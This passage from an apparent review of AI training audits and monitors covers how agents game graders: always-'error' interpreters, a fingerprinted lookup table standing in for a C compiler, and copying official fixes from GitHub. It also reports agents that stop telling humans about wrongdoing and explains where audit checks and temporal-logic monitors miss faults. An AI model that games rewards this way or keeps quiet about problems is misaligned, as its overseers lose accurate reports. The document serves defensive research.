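Adding SAEs from other layers of Gemma, from two smaller Gemma models and from summarised records raised the share of significant meta-features only from 90% to 94%. Grouping features into meta-features seems to matter more. Keeping only the interesting single features improved their results, but they still did worse than meta-features.

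### When a hint makes people worse

The 32 volunteers each answered up to ten questions, first five without a hint and then the same five pairs with one. Without hints they did no better than chance, as mentioned earlier. With hints, the results varied enormously:

| Hint | Source | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More claims about "my territory" and "your domain" | Meta-feature | 100% | +52 |
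| More focus on attacking Germany | Summary | 89% | +41 |
| More imperial role-play | Meta-feature | 83% | +35 |
| More foreign languages | Meta-feature | 20% | −28 |
| Less early elimination | Summary | 20% | −28 |
| Fewer errors with tools | Meta-feature | 25% | −23 |
| Less trouble submitting orders | Summary | 0% | −48 |

These percentages rest on few answers, since the volunteers gave only 277 responses across 18 hints. If half of those responses came with a hint, each hint has about eight responses. Eight people who guess will score at least 75% or at most 25% about 29% of the time, so around five of 18 useless hints should score that far from 50%, and eleven did. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole spread, but it could explain several of the results.

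The changes are also less exact than they look. Yan and colleagues describe comparing the same pairs with and without a hint, but every published change equals the accuracy with the hint minus about 48%, the overall average without hints. If the five pairs for one hint were unusually difficult, the hint would look harmful even if it was not.

The researchers found that several pairs for the foreign-language hint contained no foreign language. The hint was useless for those pairs, but that should have left accuracy at about 50%, not 20%. Either something misled people or they were unlucky.

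The other three low scores in the table may have a different explanation. They belong to the only three hints in the study that describe a behaviour becoming *less* common. Volunteers had to pick the excerpt that came later, which for these hints was the one with less of the behaviour. A volunteer who remembered the behaviour but forgot the direction would choose the wrong excerpt every time and score 0%. The published results cannot confirm this explanation, but it would be easy to test by rewording the hints.

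The same hypothesis sometimes affected language models and people very differently. One about foreign languages raised the language-model judges' accuracy by 34 points and lowered the human volunteers' by 28. One about the Napoleonic persona helped both groups. A team that intends to show such hypotheses to human reviewers therefore can't rely only on tests with language models.

### Ten behaviours in a prompt

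In a final experiment, Yan and colleagues tested whether the behaviours they had found help a model win. They gave an untrained Qwen3 model, again playing France, a prompt with ten behaviours and three example passages for each. It averaged 43.65 ± 8.06 points, about 14% more than the 38.20 ± 2.24 it averaged with the standard prompt.

They report ten games in each condition and a t-statistic of 2.91 (p = 0.006), where t is the gain divided by its standard error. These numbers do not fit together if the ± values are standard deviations, the usual measure of spread between games. With ten games each, the standard error is

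√(8.06²/10 + 2.24²/10) ≈ 2.65

and t is 5.45/2.65 ≈ 2.06, which gives a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07. With 20 games each, the standard error falls to 1.87 and t is 2.91, exactly as reported. If the ± values are standard errors instead, t is only about 0.65.

Either the researchers ran twice as many games as they state, or they entered the wrong number into the test. The appendix does not settle which, because it gives the full prompt but no scores for individual games. Yan and colleagues repeat the 14.2% gain in the conference abstract. If there were ten games per condition, the result is borderline, and Diplomacy results are also noisy. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which presents the software the study used to run its games, lists the high variance of matches among the obstacles to research on the game.

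Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear. The researchers say that all ten behaviours came from meta-features, but two of them, a focus on Germany and calculated risk-taking, closely match hypotheses from the summaries. Some examples also contradict their headings. One under calculated risk-taking advises safe moves and avoiding early conflict. The prompt also contains many concrete moves for France, which might have helped regardless of the headings. A control prompt of the same length, with examples from unsuccessful games, would show how much the ten behaviours contribute.

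Du and colleagues tested causation more directly, on a much smaller Qwen model trained on mathematics problems. They applied an SAE to the model's own internal activity, identified features that training had strengthened, and added those features to the untrained model as it answered problems. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Adding random directions did not have the same effect.

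Accuracy changed only modestly when the researchers ignored the format, so most of the early gain came from presenting answers in a form the grading program could parse. The feature that separated the two Diplomacy runs was also procedural, since it concerned a tool call rather than a negotiating strategy. Researchers would need an SAE for Qwen to test whether that feature caused the difference in score, because Gemma's features can tag Qwen's messages but cannot be used to change how Qwen plays.

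## Avalon-M1: rule-based checks across training sessions

Yan and colleagues studied two training runs of a single game after both had finished. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe an audit that ran throughout training and covered 147 environments. They work at General Reasoning, an eight-person laboratory that released Avalon-M1 on 23 October 2026, according to the Spanish-language article *Avalon-M1: los agentes de IA que dejan de avisar a humanos* (Blanco, 2026).

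Each round of the audit covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, where a session is one attempt at a task. If each record took two and a half hours to read, as estimated earlier for a Diplomacy game, one person would need 25,000 hours to read even the smallest round. The auditors therefore relied mainly on fixed rules that a program can apply to every session, and examined only a few sessions closely.

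### Up to nine agents with one reward

Each team has a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists. The CEO reads the task, decides how many specialists to hire and gives each one a role, such as data engineer. The agents share files and a message board, and any agent can read a teammate's full record. All are copies of one language model with 120 billion parameters, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and written.

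The tasks include writing software from scratch, betting on simulated sports seasons and proving theorems. The time limit rose from two hours to just over five during the 200 training steps. Without a limit, a team would gain nothing by dividing the work and finishing sooner.

Training adds up the rewards of all the agents in a team and, as in the Diplomacy study, compares 16 attempts at the same task. When a team scores above the average, training reinforces everything its agents wrote. If one agent copies the answer from the internet, training also rewards the eight teammates that had no information about the copying.

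The teams did learn something useful, as their average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% at the end. But the average cannot show which of the 147 environments rewarded shortcuts.

### What the auditors checked

General Reasoning had audited the environments before training began, yet Zarov and colleagues found many kinds of fault only in the records of the agents' behaviour. They ran a new round of checks every one to three days. For each session, a record listed every tool result, every error and the reason the session ended. The auditors then ran four kinds of checks:

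| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Invariants | Violations of conditions that should hold in every session, such as having only one final result |
| Failure rates | Sessions lost because the environment or the computers running it failed |
| Signatures | Signs of known tricks, such as opening the grader's files or downloading code from a hosting site |
| Scores | Many sessions with exactly the same score, and the three best sessions in each environment |

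Invariants, failure rates and signatures are tests in the sense used earlier, because someone has to write down the condition beforehand. The score check is closer to an audit, because it picks out sessions that deserve attention without identifying what is wrong with them.

For the best sessions, the auditors reconstructed the final product from the agents' edits and examined what it did. Three sessions in each of 147 environments make at most 441 per round, or 0.4% to 4.4% of the total. The auditors confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

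### 53 sessions with the same score

In one environment, teams had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that run in web browsers. Some test programs were invalid, and the correct response to those was an error. An interpreter that printed "error" for every program without running any scored 28.74, which was 75% of the best honest result.

Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with a score of exactly 28.74. Interpreters that always print "error" pass the same tests and so get the same score, while genuine interpreters tend to fail on different programs and get varied scores. An auditor can notice the cluster without having thought of the trick beforehand. Identical scores can also have innocent causes, such as many teams solving a task completely or failing at the same early step.

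Training can make this trick hard to unlearn. A team that has written half of a real interpreter may score less than 28.74, and training then makes that approach less likely. Once all 16 attempts at a task print "error", they all get the same reward. Training discards groups whose rewards are all the same, so the agents learn nothing more from that task.

A graphics task shows why the auditors also needed to look at the highest-scoring sessions. Teams had to write a driver, and 93% of the visible tests of one function expected it to fail. The top three sessions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. About 80% of each top score came from making this function fail every time. The rest of each score varied, so these sessions would not have formed a cluster.

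A random answer can score higher than a constant one. In a cryptography environment, programs had to accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, and the score multiplied the two success rates. A program that accepts everything gets 1 × 0 = 0, as intended, but one that flips a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a quarter of the available points. The auditors simulated a random guesser and calculated a score of about 12,200, compared with 1,500 for a partly finished but genuine program. If different teams guessed differently, their scores would not match, and the cluster check would miss the guessing.

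The team repaired many of these rewards with a measure called Youden's J:

J = success rate on valid inputs + success rate on invalid inputs − 1

A program that accepts everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and one that flips a coin averages 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. A perfect program scores 1. The team also began testing graders with programs that always pass, always fail or return nothing, all of which should score about zero. Bista recommends a similar test before training begins, using simple scripted policies.

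### A compiler that looked up its answers

Another task was to write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates code into instructions that a computer can run. The agents had access to the test programs. They also had access to gcc, a widely used C compiler, because the environment needed it for the final steps of building a program.

The designers had foreseen that an agent might store the correct outputs instead of writing a compiler. They therefore graded each compiler on copies of the test programs with different variable names and spacing, so that a table of stored outputs would fail if it matched only the original text.

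One agent defeated this protection by running gcc on all the test programs and storing the results in a table. To recognise an altered program, it removed comments and spacing, replaced every name with the same placeholder, and computed a short fingerprint of what remained. For example, "total = 5" and "x = 5" both become "NAME = 5", so they have the same fingerprint. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289.

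A signature that flagged gcc use would have helped little here, because honest sessions also needed gcc. However, a session that scores more than four times the best honest score ranks in the top three, and an auditor who reconstructs its product will find a table instead of a compiler.

The team then altered the programs in ways that changed the fingerprint, such as adding unnecessary brackets or writing numbers in another notation. The table now failed on 98.6% of programs. An agent could extend its clean-up to remove these changes too, so Zarov and colleagues consider generating new programs for each build the only complete fix.

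### Closing one source of answers

Some environments gave agents a real software project with a bug to fix. Programmers normally keep a project's history in a system called git, and several of these environments included the history from after the bug, so the official fix was on the agents' disk. In a set of 2,698 coding tasks released by Xiaomi, 519 had the finished code on another branch of the project.

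The team removed everything later than the version the agents were meant to work on. In a later audit of one environment, 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the project or its official repair from GitHub. These sessions averaged 0.58 points, compared with 0.05 for the others. They earned about 87% of all the reward, and most of what training strengthened in that environment came from them.

Zarov and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which agents move to the next route when one is closed. They do not report how many sessions used GitHub before the history was gone, so some may have been using it all along. Either way, the first repair was not enough. In another environment, downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

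Each environment had its own rules about which addresses agents could reach, because cutting off the internet entirely would have prevented honest teams from installing the packages they needed. The rules took several attempts to get right, because public package collections also distribute later versions of the same projects that include the fix.

The same problem appeared in tasks that required a program written from scratch in a particular language. One server supposedly written in Rust started another server written in Python. Other teams copied an existing library under a new name or passed the difficult work to an installed tool. Signatures for known tricks would miss new ones, so the auditors checked directly whether each program met the requirement, by inspecting the source code and everything that went into the finished program.

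### What the 305 fixes repaired

Over the whole run, the company made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, the separate code collections in which it keeps the environments. One repository can appear in several rows of this table:

| Fault | Repositories with a fix |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages that revealed the answer | 60 |
| Crashes, time-outs and other failures that ended sessions | 49 |
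| Second submissions that the grader scored again | 48 |
| Wrong grading or impossible tasks | 34 |
| Inputs that ended a session without receiving a grade | 24 |
| Agents interfering with one another's files, counters or grading | 24 |
| Honest work blocked, or results hidden | 23 |
| Constant answers that earned a high score | 16 |
| "From scratch" programs that relied on existing ones | 15 |
| Answers in project histories, files or online | 14 |
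| Rewards for the wrong behaviour, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
| Failures of language-model graders | 11 |
| Faulty lists of tasks | 3 |
| Lookup tables | 2 |

The 48 environments are those that adopted a general repair, so some may never have had the problem. Rewards that grow with the number of tool calls resemble the message bonus that led the Diplomacy agents to send duplicates.

Most of these faults would also affect a single agent. The clearest exception is interference between agents, which occurred in 24 repositories. Programmers call this a race because the outcome depends on which agent acts first. Suppose two specialists submit the team's work for grading at almost the same time. The grader copies the shared files, but the second submission overwrites the copy while the first test is still running, so the resulting score reflects a mixture of two versions. Each specialist's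 record shows one normal submission and one normal score, so someone reading the records separately would find nothing wrong. The team fixed such faults with locks, which let only one agent at a time use a file or grader.

Other faults do more damage when agents work together. If an agent working alone ends the session by submitting unfinished work, it loses only its own work, but a specialist in a team who does the same can stop eight colleagues. A check for results that arrive after the session ends can detect this.

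Technical failures can also make training favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose teams working in parallel would average 12 points and teams working one agent at a time would average 8. If half of the parallel sessions run out of memory and the environment wrongly returns a score of zero, their average falls to 6. Training will then discourage parallel work, even though it is better. Zarov and colleagues therefore include failure rates in their audit of the reward, since the training program treats a false zero as a real result.

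Some problems between agents would pass all four checks. For example, training deducts points from teams that hire fewer specialists than they are allowed. A team could avoid the deduction by hiring specialists and giving them nothing to do, which would cause no error, need no suspicious command and produce no unusual score. The audit also counts sessions and environments, so it doesn't show which agent started a trick or whether its teammates learned it from the message board.

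### False alarms and missed faults

Stricter rules sometimes blocked honest programs. The 23 repositories in the table include both these cases and others in which the system hid results, so the number of false alarms is unclear. During training, an honest team that gets zero for its work because of a false alarm will learn to do something else. The auditors therefore made some alarms informational. These record a suspicion without changing the score, so a real trick keeps earning reward until someone acts on the alarm. The auditors also let a later check lift a block.

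Some faults leave no command or file to search for. In a cricket-betting environment, the agents won 61.8% of their bets, while the market odds implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the model having been exposed to the real results before training. Good forecasting could also produce the gap, as could luck if there were fewer than about 530 independent bets, since a difference of 4.3 percentage points would then be within two standard errors.

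The rate of missed faults is unknown. The developers are reporting on their own audit, and nobody planted known faults to test it. The audit found many real problems, leading to 305 fixes, but there may have been 310 faults or 3,000. The checks are probably best at catching tricks that score very highly or produce identical results. A trick that raises a team from the bottom of the ranking to the middle could go unnoticed if it has no known signature. Failures to learn are also hard to find, because a team that settles for a mediocre strategy will rarely be among the top three.

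### An auditor that updates its own criteria

Hand-written signatures become outdated as agents find new tricks. In *SearchArt*, Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team (2026) considers it impractical to list every trick in fixed rules, because agents' behaviour changes during training and differs between experiments. In July 2026 the team described another method, which it used while training a language model to search the web.

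A program called the Judge Auditor examines the trajectories for reward hacking and unreliable grading. It follows a document called the Audit Skill, which contains criteria, known failures, decision rules and examples. After each experiment, the system adds newly discovered errors and tricks to the document, then tests the new version on three sets of cases:

- failures that the team has already resolved, which stay the same from one version to the next
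- tricks that people or language models have invented to fool the auditor
- normal trajectories that should not cause an alarm

To replace the old version, the new one must detect at least 95% of the hacking cases and raise false alarms on fewer than 5% of the normal trajectories. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, must average above 90% across the categories. Performance may not fall more than one percentage point below that of the last stable version. If the new version fails, the system returns to the old one and revises the update.

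A 5% false-alarm rate still produces many false alarms in a large training run, even though these limits are quite strict. Suppose 1% of 100,000 sessions contain a trick. An auditor that just meets the limits would find 950 of the 1,000 real cases and raise 4,950 false alarms, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct. If a quarter of the sessions contained a trick, as in the WebAssembly environment, about 86% would be correct.

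The thresholds also measure performance on tricks that someone has already found or invented, so a 95% detection rate gives little information about an entirely new one. *SearchArt* resembles the Avalon-M1 audit in this respect, since General Reasoning's team also responded to new tricks between rounds. The Judge Auditor's main advantage is that every change has to pass a test, so a rule for a new trick is less likely to weaken the detection of earlier ones. Hand-written signatures have the advantage of giving the same answer every time, and anyone can see why they raised an alarm.

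Neither kind of rule can replace the search for identical scores, because that search doesn't need a description of the trick. The two approaches could be combined by using unusual scores to find new tricks, then updating the criteria to check every session for them.

### Refusing without reporting

The four checks concern rewards and environments that do not work as intended, but an agent can also learn a worrying habit in an environment that works perfectly. To look for such habits, Zarov and colleagues put saved versions of the model into three invented scenarios, with 30 runs per version.

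In one scenario, the agents can take control from a human committee. In another, agents controlled by the researchers press the others to join a cyberattack that would help them pass a test. In the third, the agents are engineers who must decide whether to sign a falsified safety report about a product. In all three, the agents can report the problem to a human.

| Scenario | Harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later in training |
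|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | None of 2,400 agents did it | All runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0–3% from step 150, and 0% from step 186 |
| Falsified report | At least 99% refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |

Refusal stayed almost universal in all three scenarios. Reporting fell and stayed low in two. In the third, it fell and then recovered, so the difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant.

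The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting a human in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, but in only 70% at step 200. From step 186, the researchers used a different version of the model for the agents that urged the attack, so the last results are slightly less comparable with earlier ones. A result of zero in 30 runs does not rule out a true rate of up to about 10%.

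None of the four checks was designed to find an agent that notices something wrong, refuses to take part and continues with its own work without reporting the problem. Such an agent produces no error and needs no forbidden command, and its team may score as well as any other. A formal rule about the order of events could flag an agent that recognises a problem and doesn't later report it, but something would first have to identify that recognition in the agent's text.

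Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but their experiments do not establish this. They also did not train a single agent on the same environments with the same amount of computation, so the decline may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the shared reward. They cite earlier evidence that single agents report wrongdoing less often when tasks are more complex or offer alternatives to reporting.

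### How a shared reward can teach silence

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, studied a situation in which reporting reduces the team's reward. If a team earns a reward for completed tasks, safe or not, an agent that stops an unsafe task takes the reward away from everyone, including itself. Training may then teach the agents to stay silent even if they never agreed to hide the problem.

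Earlier methods of training models to disclose their own misbehaviour avoid this conflict. In confession training, an honest confession earns a separate reward and does not change the reward for the original answer. In self-incrimination training, an agent calls a reporting tool when it works on a hidden side task, but still continues the task.

In Casheekar and Tangirala's game, several agents witness each task, and any one of them can stop it by reporting it. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those who stayed silent about an unsafe task. In the October 2026 study, Casheekar and Tangirala examine whether such fines can teach a team to report after it has learned to stay silent.

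Suppose four agents witness one unsafe task worth 1 point, and each agent that stays silent is fined 0.375 points on average. If all four stay silent, the team gets 1 − (4 × 0.375) = −0.5. If all four report, it gets 0. If only one reports, the team loses the point and the other three are still fined, so it gets −1.125. As with the heavy crates in the warehouse, several agents must change together to reach the better outcome.

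Now suppose that all four share a policy and each independently stays silent with probability p. The expected reward is

J(p) = p⁴ − 1.5p

| Probability of silence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.69 |
| 0.72 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0 | 0 |

Training makes small changes in whichever direction raises the expected reward. A team that starts at 0.9 moves towards complete silence, because reporting slightly more often lowers its reward. Only a team that starts below about 0.72 moves towards reporting. Fines totalling more than 1 point make reporting by everyone the best outcome, but they would have to total more than 4 points to remove this trap.

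Giving the four witnesses separate policies reduces the total fines needed to 1.4. If one agent faces an expected fine of 1.1, it gains by reporting, regardless of what the others do. Once it has learned to report, the task no longer earns anything, so a fine of 0.1 is enough to make silence unprofitable for each of the other three.

Casheekar and Tangirala tested this with small neural networks on 24 arrangements of tasks and witnesses, with two training runs each. Putting the witnesses of each task in different networks reduced the share of unsafe tasks completed by 33.59 percentage points, compared with grouping the agents in other ways under the same audits. But only 9 of the 48 runs fully succeeded, meaning the agents completed fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of safe ones. Doubling the audit budget for both groupings reduced the advantage of separate networks to 4.78 points.

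When the agents shared one network but chose independently, none of the 48 runs succeeded. When a single random draw decided for all the agents, all 48 succeeded with the same audit budget. The failure therefore depends on both the shared policy and the independent choices.

The Avalon-M1 agents also share a policy and a team reward, so they could fall into a similar trap. But unlike the agents in this game, they can read one another's messages and coordinate. Zarov and colleagues do not describe training tasks in which a report made the team lose its reward, so the game cannot explain the decline they measured.

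Random fines also assume that an auditor can tell whether an agent stayed silent about unsafe work. This is easier than searching every session for unknown faults, because each audit concerns one agent's decision. But the auditor still has to know what counts as unsafe. Somebody also has to read the reports. Casheekar and Tangirala cite an experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs and some complained about fraudulent submissions. Nobody monitored the complaint channel during the run, and the fraud continued.

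## Teams of language-model agents checked against stated rules

The checks on Avalon-M1 looked for broken conditions and known tricks in whole sessions, but did not track which agent was responsible for which piece of work. Two methods from 2026 use more detailed requirements, which somebody has to write beforehand. One keeps a ledger of the work each agent in a team has to do, and the other checks whether events happened in the right order. Researchers have compared both methods against language-model judges, which classify or score recorded behaviour.

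### A ledger of work

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, present iCORE-Audit, a program that keeps three linked records while a team works:

- The cooperation graph shows what happened. It contains each action, the agent that took it, and outputs such as messages and test results, with arrows to the later actions that used them.
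- The obligation graph shows what has to be done. Each piece of work has a status (such as ready, blocked, submitted or accepted), an assigned agent, and links to the work it depends on.
- The audit map connects the two. Every change in the state of the work needs a certificate, which records the evidence for it.

Suppose agent A has to write a program, B has to test it, and C has to publish it. When B runs the tests, the cooperation graph gains an action and a test report. The audit map links the report to B's task, whose status can then change to accepted. If B only writes "tests done", there is no report to link, and the status does not change.

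The ledger therefore shows which agent owes a piece of work, but not to whom. An auditor can often infer the other agent from the dependencies. In the example, publishing depends on testing, so C is waiting for B.

The program looks for six kinds of fault:

| Fault | How the program detects it |
|---|---|
| Duplicate work | An agent completes something that is already complete |
| Poor assignment | Another available agent has an expected contribution more than 0.05 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
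| Blocked dependency | An agent works on something before the work it depends on is finished |
| Missing evidence | A change in the work has no valid certificate |
| Unsupported completion | The ledger lists work as closed, but no valid result supports this |
| Incomplete submission | The team submits while required work is unfinished |

It also calculates a quality score by averaging the share of work that has full evidence and the share assigned to the best available agent or one nearly as good. If three of four equally important pieces of work have full evidence and two of the four are assigned to such agents, the score is (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625.

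When the program finds a fault or the team stops making progress, the program sends a diagnosis to one of the agents, which proposes a repair. An agent could raise the score by deleting difficult work from the ledger. To prevent this, the program freezes the list of affected work before it requests the repair, and counts any work that disappears without evidence as a fault.

The score would still not reflect the idle specialists that an Avalon-M1 team could hire to avoid a deduction. An idle specialist has no work in the ledger, so it makes no unsupported claims that would lower the score. Because all the agents are copies of one model, a designer would probably give them equal expected contributions, in which case no reassignment would look better. A person could still identify the idle agents by reading the obligation graph.

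### How iCORE-Audit did against a judge

Zhang and colleagues ran 540 controlled episodes, in which a small neural network chose the actions, and 108 episodes in which Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model with half a billion parameters, chose them. All episodes used teams of three agents. The language model picked from a list of actions that already included the values needed for the task, so the test measured coordination rather than problem-solving.

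The researchers introduced the faults themselves. In separate controlled conditions, they removed evidence with 65% probability, redirected assignments to the least capable agent with 75% probability, replaced 30% of actions with waiting, or delayed certificates by two rounds. Another condition had no added faults. Half of the episodes with real models had a milder mixture of faults, and the other half had none.

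| System | What it used | Quality, controlled | Final performance, controlled | Quality, real model | Final performance, real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Nothing | 0.684 | 0.638 | 0.586 | 0.356 |
| Interaction-only | Cooperation graph | 0.680 | 0.662 | 0.586 | 0.356 |
| Task-only | Obligation graph | 0.738 | 0.654 | 0.683 | 0.495 |
| Judge | Log of events | 0.686 | 0.671 | 0.586 | 0.356 |
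| iCORE-Observe | All three records, without intervening | 0.684 | 0.638 | 0.586 | 0.356 |
| iCORE-Audit | All three records | 0.799 | 0.789 | 0.850 | 0.667 |

Final performance is the weighted share of required results that were correct. It is more informative than the quality score, on which iCORE-Audit has an advantage because it rejects any repair that would lower the quality of the affected work.

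The researchers also measured how well each system detected faults before anyone intervened. They used the F1 score, as *SearchArt* did for its auditor. Its formula uses precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real faults that the auditor finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are 16 faults and an auditor raises 10 alarms, 8 of them correct, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62, compared with an F1 of 1 for a perfect auditor.

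In the real-model episodes, the judge had an F1 of 0.640 for unsupported work and 0.031 for poor assignments. The cooperation graph alone scored 0.952 for unsupported work and 0 for poor assignments, while the obligation graph alone scored 0 and 1. The full set of records scored 1 for both. Since the researchers defined the faults in terms of those same records, the perfect scores mostly confirm that the records contain the information needed to detect them.

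This is weak evidence against language-model judges in general. In the controlled episodes, the "judge" was a fixed procedure rather than a language model, and it chose the first suggested alternative 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random. In the real-model episodes, the judge was given a summary of the last 12 events and had no access to the ledger. Qwen2.5-0.5B is the only language model that Zhang and colleagues name. A larger model with the full ledger might do much better.

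The ledger is also only as reliable as the program that checks the evidence. In a further test, the researchers made this program accept wrong results with a probability of 65%. Final performance fell from 1.000 to 0.704, but the quality score fell only from 0.818 to 0.812, so an engineer watching only the score would have missed the problem.

### A rule about the order of events

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about when things happen. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls it the dominant language for specifying how language-model agents should behave. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use a version called linear temporal logic, which treats a log as a single sequence of steps. It adds symbols for time to the usual ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or"):

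| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □p | p is true now and at every later step |
| ◇p | p is true now or at some later step |
| ○p | p is true at the next step |
| p U q | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step until then |

Take the rule "no submission before a second agent has reviewed the work". Let *submit* be true at a step where an agent submits the work, and *review* at a step where an agent other than the author reviews it. The rule is then

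(¬submit U review) ∨ □¬submit

The first part means that nobody submits until a review has happened. On its own, it would also require a review eventually, so the second part allows for a team that never submits anything.

The monitoring program, called TRAC, reads the log one step at a time. A labeller decides which labels are true at that step, and the program then rewrites the rule as whatever still has to hold for the rest of the log. Here is a short invented log:

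| Step | Event | submit | review | What remains of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A writes the code | No | No | The whole rule |
| 2 | A reviews its own code | No | No | The whole rule |
| 3 | A submits the code | Yes | No | False, so the rule is violated |
| 4 | B reviews the code | No | Yes | Still violated |

At step 3, the first part fails because the submission came before any review by another agent, and the second part fails because there was a submission. B's later review cannot undo this. If B had reviewed the code at step 3 and A had submitted it at step 4, the rule would have become true at step 3. The program also keeps the steps that led to its verdict, so an engineer can see why it raised an alarm.

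Small details in a rule's wording can cause false alarms. In their tests, Alamdari and colleagues used a version of TRAC that restarts a rule after each verdict to detect repeated violations. With the rule above, this would cause a false alarm, because B's review satisfies the rule, the program restarts it, and A's submission at the next step then looks like a submission without a review. A safer formula is □(submit → reviewed), where → means "implies" and *reviewed* is true when another agent has reviewed the current version. This would also catch an author who changes the code after the review, but the labeller would have to track versions.

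No finite log can violate a rule that only requires something to happen "eventually". For the Avalon-M1 agents that recognised wrongdoing without reporting it, one could write □(recognise → ◇report), which requires an agent that recognises wrongdoing to report it eventually. However long the log is, the agent might still report the problem later, so TRAC would always return "not violated or satisfied yet". A useful rule needs a deadline, such as a report within 20 steps.

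### Temporal logic against language-model judges

Alamdari and colleagues had language-model agents deliver 20 packages by truck, cook a meal and use a thermometer in simulated environments with 4 to 27 rules. One kitchen rule was to examine any item in the step after taking it. The agents received the rules but sometimes broke them. The researchers compared TRAC, with a language model as its labeller, with language models that judged the logs directly. Some judges received only the log and the rules, some also saw examples of violations, and some saw the correct labels for every step as well.

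TRAC had the highest F1 score in all three environments. Even with small models as labellers, it outperformed the largest judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably help, which suggests that their errors came from reasoning about the order of events rather than from recognising what happened.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers generated random logs and asked models whether event A occurred and event B occurred at some later point. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about 10 steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled this rule well even over long gaps, but they also did worse when the rule had many branches. More rules or more details per step also lowered accuracy.

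The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the ground truth came from running the same program that TRAC uses, but with perfect labels. Suppose the rule is to load a package at most once, and an agent loads it three times. After the second load, the program reports a violation and starts checking the rule afresh, so it treats the third load as the first. A judge that reasonably flags the third load as another violation would lose points.

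The results also apply only to the models and setups tested. The strongest judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and the models had no tools in the random-log experiment. A judge that could write and run a short program might use it to check the order. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that future research try something similar, in which language models write the monitors as code.

### When the labels are wrong

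If the labels are right, the logic identifies violations without error, but a language model usually has to supply the labels. Between 87% and 99% of labels were correct in the cooking and thermometer tasks, but only 77% to 79% were correct in the truck task, even with the best models.

Many wrong labels are harmless, but a single one can hide a violation. Suppose a labeller wrongly reports a review at 1% of steps, perhaps because it mistakes "I'll look at this later" for a review. If there are 50 steps before a submission and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false review is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The original rule would then accept a submission that nobody had reviewed. If the labeller instead misses a real review, the result is a false alarm.

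Software can supply some labels without a language model. For example, a submission tool can record exactly when an agent used it and which file the agent submitted. Judging whether a message is a genuine review is harder. A language model is most useful for labels like this, but it is also most likely to get them wrong.

### From one agent's log to a team's

Several language models produced the logs in these tests, but each log records only one agent's actions. The rules concern that agent's own behaviour, such as going through a door after opening it. The F1 scores therefore do not show how well TRAC would work on agents that interact.

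Checking a team against rules requires a log that records who did what. If the log contains only "review completed", no formula can establish whether the reviewer was also the author. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study of recorded attacks on agents, concludes that the value of monitoring depends as much on what the log records as on what the rule notation can express.

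The notation also needs a way to refer to "a different agent". Linear temporal logic has only fixed labels, so a team of nine agents working on 20 files would need 180 labels just to record which agent reviewed which file. The study instead uses metric first-order temporal logic, which can express statements about all files or agents at once. With it, one could write that for every file and every author, nobody submits the file until an agent other than that author has reviewed it.

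Events also need an agreed order. If A submits and B posts a review at almost the same moment on different machines, the machines' clocks may not show which came first. It matters whether A's submission could have taken the review into account. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, mentions logics of the "causal past" that address this kind of ordering for distributed agents. It also notes that simple temporal logic cannot express a limit on a rate, such as "no more than 5% false alarms over the last 1,000 steps".

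Researchers have long used temporal logic to check conventional multi-agent programs, but *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known use of it to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. The paper's system checks simpler rules on individual messages because a full proof would be impractical in a running system.

### Where to spend a limited number of checks

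Labelling or judging every step with a language model is expensive, and the cost grows with the size of the team. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that chooses which outputs a language-model auditor should check, rather than detecting faults itself with fixed rules. The auditor reads each selected output and everything that led to it since the previous check.

Each output gets a weight:

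weight = rounds since the last check of that agent × number of outputs it can affect, including itself

The program then estimates how much unchecked material a check would keep from reaching later outputs. Suppose A's output goes to B, B's to C and C's to D, and each agent had a check one round ago:

| Output | Weight | Total weight up to here | Later outputs | Benefit of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
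| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
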